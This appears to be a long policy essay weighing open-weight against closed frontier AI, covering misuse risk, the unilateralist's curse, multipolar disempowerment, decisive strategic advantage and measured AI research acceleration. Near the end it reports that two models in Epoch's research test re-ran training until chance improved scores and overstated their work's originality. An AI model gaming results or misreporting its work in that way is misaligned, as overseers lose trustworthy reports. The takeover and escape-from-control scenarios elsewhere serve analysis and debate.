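Most countries have no company that can train a frontier model. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes Vitalik Buterin's fear that these countries will depend on a few foreign firms. The big laboratories' plans for sharing the wealth from AI don't reassure him, because they focus on people in the laboratories' own countries. In EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he warns that people elsewhere might have no legally binding claim to that wealth.

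This dependence has already caused trouble. In 2026 the American government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and later abandoned them. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, the controls would probably have stopped Chinese companies from distilling the models, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using them. A foreign hospital that had built its record-keeping around Fable would have had no say in the decision, whereas the American government could not have switched off a model the hospital had downloaded.

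The obvious objection is that the hospital has only changed suppliers. It still needs chips, most likely from Nvidia, and in a year or two it will need a better open model, which at the moment would probably come from China. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi suspects that Chinese industrial policy helps pay for these models, though he stresses that outsiders can only speculate about how much. A country that relies on Kimi may therefore depend on decisions in Beijing.

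However, missing an upgrade is much less serious than losing a service overnight. A government that can choose between Chinese, American and French models also has more bargaining power. This argument needs fewer assumptions than the others, and it would hold even if AI never became very dangerous. For the same reason, it is more about independence than safety. A country could be free of foreign control and still suffer badly from AI-assisted crime.

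### Who signed the letter

Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies that had signed the letter by early August. When it came out on 24 July, a White House official had just accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that sanctions were an option, as Lawfare reported. The signatories defended distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models. They asked the government to address unlawful copying through targeted rules and not to restrict distillation itself.

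Many of them stand to make money if open models spread.

| Signatories | What they gain from open models |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel | More customers who need chips |
| Microsoft, CoreWeave, Together AI | More customers who rent hardware |
| Replit, Notion, Perplexity | Cheaper models to build products on |
| Meta, Mistral | More users for the models they publish |
| Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst | Higher returns on investments in such companies |

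Konwinski has a stake too, as a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, both of which signed.

This doesn't show that the signatories are wrong, but it does make their number weak evidence about whether open models are safe, and the letter cites no studies on that question. The call for wider access to compute is a sensible response to the concentration of chips, but wider access would also bring business to the companies that sell them.

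OpenAI's signature is more surprising, since the company mostly sells closed models, which other companies could distil. But Altman seems to think OpenAI can afford the distillation. In a July interview described in 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he said that distillation was not among his ten biggest worries, because the income from running models for customers would cover the cost of training them.

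Anthropic did not sign. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. Anthropic also has a financial interest, because its revenue comes from models that competitors would like to copy.

### A plan that everyone could follow

Buterin also makes an ethical argument, asking whether a plan would still be good if everyone followed it. He credits this test to the early essays of the blogger Scott Alexander and relates it to the Golden Rule and to Kant. He reasons that in most serious conflicts, both sides sincerely believe they are right. A plan that works only in the hands of good people is therefore dangerous, because bad or mistaken people will consider themselves good and use it too.

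Alexander similarly called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it gives an advantage to the side that is right, whereas violence works equally well for either side.

Buterin uses the rule to argue against Alexander, who had criticised the idea that employees of reckless AI companies should resign and warn the public. Alexander wanted to keep open what he calls "Plan C", in which safety-minded companies race ahead and then use their lead to make a powerful AI safe. If three companies adopt Plan C, each believes it is the careful one and so sees the other two as a threat, particularly if they move faster or have weaker safeguards. None can slow down until it has a comfortable lead, and only one can have the lead, so the three end up racing each other even though they all want safety.

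Alexander's defenders can say that this misses the purpose of a fallback plan. According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander still supports a global pause, which he calls "Plan A". That plan easily passes Buterin's test. Plan C is meant for a world in which other companies refuse to pause, so it seems odd to judge it by imagining that everyone else is equally careful.

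Buterin's rule is still somewhat persuasive here, since a company can be wrong to think it is the careful one. The rule is most convincing when the leading companies have similar safety records. If one of them is plainly reckless, the others have a much better reason to stay ahead of it.

The rule also limits what supporters of open models can ask for. Publishing every model, including one that could help to start a pandemic, might be terrible, and Buterin doesn't propose it. Since 2023 he has promoted "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over others. In his 2023 essay, BeInCrypto reported, he claimed that most people would rather wait ten more years for advanced AI than let one group monopolise it. In a January 2025 follow-up, covered by Bitcoinist, he imagined a new disease that might once have been five times worse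 than Covid but comes to nothing because of open-source air monitoring and vaccine code that people can update at once.

He has also suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights between several jurisdictions so that no single organisation could control all of them. The model would have many holders, but its weights would not be open, because no holder could use it alone. This might suit a model that is too dangerous to publish but too important for one company to control, although the holders would have to agree on how to use it.

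### Whether history is a good guide

Naam thinks the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI. He says the printing press, the internet and mobile phones all did some harm but improved life overall. In his view, anyone who claims AI is different should have extremely strong evidence, and hypothetical scenarios are not enough. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from a similar premise in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and object to treating AI as something like a separate species.

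But Naam's examples are all technologies that governments allowed to spread. Nuclear weapons are missing from his list, and few people believe the world would be safer if everyone had them. A fair test would also have to include technologies that governments restricted because they looked too dangerous.

AI may also improve too quickly for the comparison with the printing press to hold, since societies had centuries to get used to the press. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress won't stop at the human level. It gives the example of the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Buterin says that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024 and that AI was proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

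Waiting for strong evidence that AI is different is also risky, because the first convincing proof could be a disaster that kills most people. Naam could make the same argument about tyranny, since a dictatorship with unbeatable AI might never fall. He argues that the controls people propose for AI are themselves a step towards such a dictatorship. Both sides fear an irreversible mistake, so assigning the burden of proof to one of them doesn't settle much.

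Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that one AI model, by itself, could pose a material risk of human extinction. In that case, five independent systems could well be more dangerous than one, because only one of them would have to go wrong.

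## The case that wide access is too dangerous

Many opponents of wide access worry more about somebody using a weaker model to kill a lot of people than about a much stronger model that could wipe out humanity by itself. Others fear that competition will push humans out of important decisions even though nobody wants that, or that a world with many holders of advanced AI could never agree to slow down. People often treat these three arguments as one, but it is possible to accept one and reject the others, and they don't count equally against open weights.

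### Misuse by a few people

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Like a drawn ball, a model's weights can't be taken back once released.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass were enough. Physicists could not keep this secret for long, since they could persuade colleagues to stop publishing only by telling them why. A government could ban glass, but pieces of it would still be everywhere. Sooner or later hundreds of people would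 each destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happens. Bostrom calls the people who would do such things even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual".

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

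The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five people with some training needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a disease that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

The danger of open-weight models therefore largely depends on whether they can help such a team produce such a disease. A model supplies knowledge, but the team still needs materials, equipment and some laboratory skill. The comparison with easy nuclear weapons is weakest here, because glass and batteries are easy to get, while all DNA synthesis could be handled by a few closely monitored companies, as Bostrom himself suggests.

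The danger also depends on how many people would try. Bostrom names two groups, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, that sought both nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Two is well short of the ten that Kokotajlo asked to see, but a good enough model might let one person do what used to take a group. *It Is Untenable* also warns that states such as North Korea and Iran, which may never train a frontier model, could combine an open one with their existing armies, hackers and computers.

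### One sum and its assumptions

Suppose *N* people or groups are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent chance *p* of doing so in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

With 1,000 actors and a yearly chance of 0.1% each, *P* is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With five actors it would be about 0.5%. This is the simplest argument for keeping the number of holders small. But the 0.1% is invented, and different assumptions can change the result a lot.

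| Assumptions | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent actors, 0.1% each | 63% |
| The same actors in ten groups of 100, each group acting as one | 1% |
| Ten actors with 10% each, and 990 harmless ones | 65% |
| 1,000 actors, but defenders stop nine attacks in ten | 10% |
| 1,000 actors, but defenders stop 99 attacks in 100 | 1% |

Whether the actors decide independently makes the biggest difference. If they belong to a few movements whose members all attack or all hold back, most years would pass without an attack, but the attacks would come together, which could overwhelm defenders who would have coped with one at a time. Bostrom also expects that one successful attack would give people everywhere the idea, which would raise *p* for all of them.

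Unequal ability hardly changes the total in the table, but it means that almost all the risk comes from ten actors. Giving the model to another million harmless people would add nothing to that risk. *N* is therefore the number of people with both the means and the motive to do harm, and a download count is a poor measure of it.

Even a very small *p* is a problem if it stays constant. At 0.01%, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 10% in one year but 63% over ten. If *p* starts at 0.01% but halves every year because defences improve, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never adds up to more than 0.2, and the chance that one ever happens is about 18%. But *p* could rise if attackers can download a better model every few months. So the danger depends on how many people have open models and on how fast defences improve compared with those models.

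Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want to attack, would cut this kind of risk by only 5 to 10%, whether through better mental health care or by catching extremists early. Nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require, and the number could be anywhere from one to ten thousand. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. If each factor of ten in that range is equally likely, the chance of this is about 7.5%. By the same reasoning, a thousandfold cut in the number of people who can get hold of a dangerous model would help far more, and only closed developers can make such a cut.

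A section of Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) is headed "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". His reason is that anyone can strip out a published model's safeguards. He limits the claim to sufficiently advanced models, and admits that the level at which they become dangerous has turned out higher than he expected. He also expects smaller disasters before the largest ones, which would give people a chance to react. But if models become dangerous only above a certain level, supporters can't use the harmlessness of past releases as proof that the next one is safe.

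### Publishers who mean well

A malicious user needs somebody to publish the model first, and that person may have good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement. The most optimistic of them decides for the rest. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859, and Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, did so because he thought a few would do little harm.

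Let *V* be the true value of publishing a model, and suppose it is negative. Each developer estimates *V* with a random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, a given developer publishes by mistake with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The chance that at least one of *N* developers does so is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If the true value of publishing, *V*, is −1 and developers' errors in estimating it are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, then the chance *p* that any one developer publishes is 16%. The chance that at least one publishes is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten, even though all of them want what is best for the world and their estimates are right on average.

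Developers who know about the curse can allow for it. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, the best rule for four developers who cannot talk to one another is for each to publish only if its own estimate is at least 1, instead of 0. In the example above, this would lower the chance of a mistaken release from 50% to about 9%. If the developers can talk, a majority vote works well. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines. They reached agreement at a conference in Asilomar the following February.

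*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* corrects the common belief that agents are inherently subject to the unilateralist's curse. But its remedy requires developers to put the common good first. A company that publishes weights to win customers or hurt a competitor won't raise its threshold for release on the basis of a theoretical model.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further. It defends those who act alone and notes that people often bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the difficult case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than the ones who did damage. Both sides have a point, but Ellsberg's leak could do only limited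 harm. Acting alone is much harder to defend when a mistake could kill millions of people and nobody can undo it.

### Harm that nobody intends

The dangers described so far all require someone to attack or to misjudge a release. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) presents stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is mainly responsible.

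In the first story, several companies sell software that helps managers make decisions, and it works so well that it soon replaces the managers. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly everyone adopts it. The most automated firms, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, start trading mostly with each other and eventually need nothing from anyone else. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. People get plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the firms have harmed anyone. By the time everybody agrees that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the firms too much to shut them down. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

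Critch then changes the details, but the result is the same each time. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and business moves from countries with strict regulation to countries with laxer rules. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even if different people lead at different moments and someone wanders off and catches up later. If competition drives the process, fixing or closing one company does little good, because another takes its place.

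The story doesn't fully explain why the owners put up with it. If each firm's AI does what its shareholders want, they can tell it to spend some of the profits on clean water, and keeping humans alive would cost very little in such a rich economy. But owners may lose control well before that point. Suppose one board reviews its AI's important decisions every week, and a competitor's board does so once a year. The competitor closes deals faster, so the first board gives up its weekly reviews, even though both boards would prefer weekly reviews and both AIs have followed instructions throughout.

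*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. If AI does most of the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies and police the streets with machines. They would then resemble states funded by oil revenue, which have less reason to care what their citizens want.

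Fixing one problem can create another. For example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent either a milder outcome, in which people are rich but have less and less say, or a worse one, in which people cannot afford land, energy or food.

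*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption has held so far, but the longer the process takes, the more likely a financial crash, a war or angry voters will interrupt it, and Kulveit and colleagues give no dates. Their account is more convincing as a description of the pressures than as a forecast of where those pressures lead.

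Five closed companies that sell AI to competing businesses and armies would create the same pressure, even if nobody released open weights. Open weights could add to it by lowering prices, and a government whose AI supplier refused to help automate its police could download a model instead. But banning open weights would leave most of the problem in place.

The argument is a stronger objection to Naam's hope that plurality will protect people. Thousands of companies and dozens of states could keep one another in check while ordinary people lost their influence over all of them. Giving everyone a personal AI would not restore that influence, because an employer who no longer needs a worker doesn't need the worker's AI either.

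### Too many parties to an agreement

Both boards in the example would sign an agreement to keep their weekly reviews, and leading AI developers may be in a similar position. Mowshowitz's post quotes an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who would probably press a magic button to slow AI development worldwide. It also quotes Michaël Trazzi, who had seen private messages in which two of the four leading AI chief executives said roughly the same.

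Mowshowitz calls this a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all take part, but each can catch a hare alone. If one goes after a hare, the others catch nothing. It is an equilibrium for everyone to hunt the stag, and also for everyone to hunt hares.

More hunters make it harder. Suppose a slowdown is worth 3 to each developer if all take part, racing is worth 1 whatever the others do, and slowing down while somebody else races is worth 0. If each of the others independently takes part with probability *q*, slowing down is the better choice only if

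*3q^(N−1) > 1*

With two developers, each has to be at least 33% sure of the other. With five, each has to be 76% sure of every other developer, and with a hundred, 99% sure.

These payoffs favor an agreement. If a developer could gain a decisive lead by racing while the others slowed down, racing might be worth 5 to it. It would then want to break the agreement even if it were certain that everyone else would keep it. The parties would then need inspectors and penalties, and more parties would mean more places to inspect.

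But developers in a closed oligopoly also race each other. The five in the example would still need to trust each other a lot, and the companies with the best closed models were competing hard in 2026 despite the private messages. A pause on training also requires cooperation from only the dozen or so companies that can train the largest models, so the number of users is much less of an obstacle than it first appears.

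Open models complicate a pause in AI development. If only the closed developers stopped, open ones could catch up within about four months at their recent pace, though they might also slow down, because they learn partly from closed models. *It Is Untenable* points out that a slowdown might make misuse more likely even if it made the leading laboratories safer, because people would have more time to misuse the open models already in circulation before superintelligent systems were available to stop them.

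If an agreement needs everyone's consent, one refusal can block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five countries can veto a resolution that the rest support.

Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, asks what it would take to keep power balanced on purpose. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Simply building one and giving it to everyone won't work, since the builder may decide to keep it. Dickens therefore sketches a gradual plan:

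1. Everyone gets a personal AI that is smart but not superintelligent.
2. Developers improve it only a little, so that the new version could not defeat all the old ones combined.
3. Everyone gets the new version, and the developers start again from step 2.

If a developer kept the new version, it would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it couldn't win. Dickens gives the plan perhaps a 1 to 10% chance of working. Open-weight developers already do something like the third step, a few months late. Nobody enforces the second step. Dickens argues that enforcing it would require a binding treaty, a ban on AI that improves itself, monitoring of chips and a way to shut down rule-breakers, such as a remote kill switch on every data centre. Countries that had all this could pause AI development altogether, which Dickens would prefer.

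A kill switch on data centres would not stop a copy of a model on somebody's laptop. Mowshowitz says the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, effectively exempts open-weight models because they can't have such a switch.

Dickens also worries that many superintelligent AIs with different goals might fight wars or threaten each other with torture, and carry out the threats so that others take them seriously. Dickens's other worry is that a balance of power protects only those who hold some power, so it would not protect factory-farmed chickens, which will have no superintelligent assistant to defend them.

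*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes a position between one holder and many. It argues that several great powers should keep each other in check, while terrorists and small hostile states should have no access to dangerous AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI, whether by quietly spoiling a training run or by bombing a data centre. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter such attempts. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

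The threat of sabotage can work only if rivals can see each other's projects and reach them. That is plausible for a few enormous data centres but would be harder with fifty serious developers, and sabotage cannot remove a model that people have already downloaded. The arrangement is dangerous even with few parties, since a state may misread what a rival is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They also share Naam's fear of a single winner, warning that a state that alone possessed superintelligence could use AI surveillance to create an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

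### Watching everyone to stop a few

Supporters of plurality want many holders of advanced AI so that nobody can become a tyrant. The argument that troubles them most is that wide access would give the government the power over its citizens that they want to prevent. If anyone can obtain a model that helps to kill millions, the government has to find the few who will use it that way before they act. It doesn't know who they are, so it has to watch everybody.

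Mowshowitz expects that, unless people lose control altogether, governments would respond to sufficiently advanced open models with at least a partial panopticon (a system in which the authorities can see everyone) and possibly an authoritarian dystopia. He says everyone would have been a lot freer if developers had kept the weights private.

Bostrom describes what a complete version might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI watches the recordings and alerts an officer if someone's hands or surroundings look suspicious. The officer can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global GDP.

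False accusations may be a bigger problem than the expense. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out mass murder whatever the punishment, which means at least 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If the system caught all 8,000 but also flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would accuse eight million innocent people, or a thousand for every would-be murderer. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter.

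Even Kokotajlo's reassuring account of open models relies on surveillance by superintelligent systems with access to American intelligence agencies' data. People in that world might be safe from an open model but would have very little privacy.

Governments would need to watch everyone only if narrower measures failed. Bostrom recommends starting with measures such as background checks in certain laboratories, tracking of key equipment and stricter rules for companies that supply biologists. These would affect thousands of people instead of billions, and they might be enough to control weapons that need a laboratory. They would do nothing about hacking, but Bostrom points out that today's cyberattacks are far less destructive than nuclear weapons. Society can tolerate a few successful attacks of that size, so it doesn't need to catch every attacker in advance.

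Surveillance also wouldn't have to create a singleton. Two hundred governments could each watch their own citizens, and the world would still have many powers, though it would be a miserable place to live. Bostrom doubts this would be enough against the worst weapons. A country that refused to watch its people could become a safe haven for those planning an attack, so other countries would have good reason to force it to comply. Preventing such an attack may therefore also require strong global government.

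Bostrom accepts that such a system could entrench a tyranny, and he doesn't claim that its benefits outweigh that risk. As one safeguard, he suggests letting it operate only with the permission of several independent parties, much as Buterin would split a dangerous model's weights between jurisdictions. But Bostrom warns that the system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. To be sure of having it in time, a government would have to build the machinery of a police state before it had proof of a threat, and the threat might never come.

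Keeping AI closed doesn't avoid this choice, because the companies and governments with the best models would have the same surveillance tools and fewer rivals to stop them from using them. If each of five such holders has a 1% chance per year of seizing power, the chance that at least one does so is about 5% in a year and 39% over ten years. Both figures are lower than the 63% in a single year from a thousand dangerous users, but well above the 1% that remains if defenders stop 99 attacks in 100. All these inputs are guesses. Anyone who wants to restrict open weights for safety has to believe that the few remaining holders are very trustworthy, or that defences against everyone else will be poor.

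## The case that it would not last

Some people expect wide access to advanced AI to end even if people choose to keep it, because one developer, or a few, will get so far ahead that everyone else's models hardly matter. Open models might still come out every few months, but having one would no longer give anyone much power. The arguments for and against wide access both assume instead that people can choose to keep it.

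### Decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known statement of this expectation. Bostrom says a project has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for it to take complete control of the world. Whether any project gets one depends largely on how the leader's head start compares with the time AI takes to go from about human level to far above it. If that takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it takes years, several projects will probably make the transition at the same time. If it takes months, Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible. Closed developers now have a head start of roughly a few months over open ones.

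A country or company with such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't take over the world. Bostrom expects a superintelligent machine to hesitate less, partly because it would be surer of winning and would have no internal factions to manage.

The economist Robin Hanson has disagreed since at least 2008, when he debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson accepts that the world economy could grow fast enough to double within months or even weeks, but he doubts that one project could keep that growth to itself. In his view, ability consists of a huge number of separate tools and pieces of knowledge, most innovations are small, and other people soon buy or copy them. To get far ahead of everyone else, one team would have to invent more than the rest of the world combined.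 Britain industrialised first and became very powerful, but by the end of the nineteenth century the United States and Germany were each making more steel.

The same history looks worse from India or China. Vitalik Buterin points out that people outside Europe soon had to face industrialised opponents without having industry themselves. So even if Hanson is right that no single actor will win, most of the world could still spend decades at the mercy of a few.

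So far, AI has developed much as Hanson would predict. Laboratories have borrowed each other's methods, and new abilities have spread within months. Bostrom's scenario depends on AI that does a large share of AI research, which was mostly missing until recently.

### Why a lead could grow by itself

*Technical primer*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, describes a loop in which AI systems help to build better ones, which are then even more useful for the next round of research. AISI notes that people often use "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which the loop needs no human. It also says that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

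Open-weight developers can use AI in their research too, but the leaders have better AI to use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies have stronger models than the ones they release, and that they run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. Such heavy use is expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. At that rate, one researcher's bills would exceed $8 million a year, which few universities could afford even if the model itself were free.

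Compute also limits how many ideas a laboratory can test. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help researchers must be getting if AI has doubled a laboratory's overall rate of progress:

1. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, which make each unit of compute go further. Suppose each used to supply half. If the growth of training compute stays the same, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for anything from two to three times.
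2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(work × compute). With the same compute, discovering things three times as fast takes nine times as much work, and twice as fast takes four times as much.
3. The easy discoveries come first, so the help has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that it is now about tenfold.

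Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up from internal models. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring more researchers could not achieve that, because ten people working together don't get ten times as much done as one.

The formula in the second step also shows why a free copy of the best model would not make a small laboratory equal to a large one. A small laboratory with equally good researchers but a hundredth of the compute for experiments would improve its methods a tenth as fast. If the researchers were AIs running on its chips, it would also have a hundredth as many of them, and would improve its methods only a hundredth as fast.

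Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that countries such as India, Japan and South Korea will never catch up if training continues to need enormous amounts of power, chips and money, and if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves.

Segal is less sure who would hold the lead. Companies that achieved superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power, but their governments might intervene. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using the company's Claude model in operations in Iran.

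Foreign governments might also act pre-emptively. *It Is Untenable* asks how rival states would react if they feared a permanent shift in the balance of power. An attack on the leader's data centres, of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues expect, could end its lead, but it could also start a war.

### How the same lag can become a larger gap

The size of a lead in months can stay the same while the lead becomes much more important. If capability doubles every *d* months, a follower that trails by *L* months is behind by a factor of

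*2^(L/d)*

| Capability doubles every | Gap with a four-month lag | Gap with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 64 times |

This argument works only if capability is measured by something that can keep doubling. A test score can't, since it stops at 100%. One candidate is effective compute, the amount of compute an older training method would need to produce an equally good model. Another is the amount of research a laboratory's AIs finish in a day. Neither translates directly into power. A developer could be 64 times ahead in effective compute and still be unable to disarm a country with nuclear submarines. OpenAI could not dictate to anyone even when the early open models were far behind by any such measure.

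The calculation also assumes that both sides speed up together. Suppose they have been moving at the same pace, four months apart, and then the leader doubles its speed while the follower doesn't. The lag will still measure four months for the next four months, because the follower is only now reaching levels that the leader reached before it sped up. After a year the lag will be eight months, and the leader will be ahead by as much progress as it used to make in 16 months. A steady lag is therefore poor evidence that nobody has begun to pull away, especially if it covers only released models.

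### What the laboratories' own data show

The most detailed evidence of a speed-up comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

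METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR based this estimate on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

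If this doubling of speed cut the doubling time of effective compute from six months to three, an open developer four months behind would trail by a factor of 2.5 instead of 1.6. That change is noticeable but nowhere near a decisive advantage. A decisive advantage would require the acceleration to reinforce itself for some time.

The estimate is also fragile. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which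 suggests that it thinks it knows things its competitors don't.

Even so, the result was higher than many informed people had expected. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump with Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

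*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can do a whole research project by itself. Epoch gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a new method for post-training. It compared their results with a recent method developed by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced this method.

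On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for this. Fable's technique didn't help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated the originality of their work in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably memorised the human paper still could not match its result.

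This is hard evidence against the idea that AI can already improve itself without people, but it doesn't contradict METR. An AI that is bad at inventing methods can still double a laboratory's pace by writing code, running experiments and finding bugs for researchers who have good ideas. Epoch also tested only one problem, with a tiny fraction of a leading laboratory's compute.

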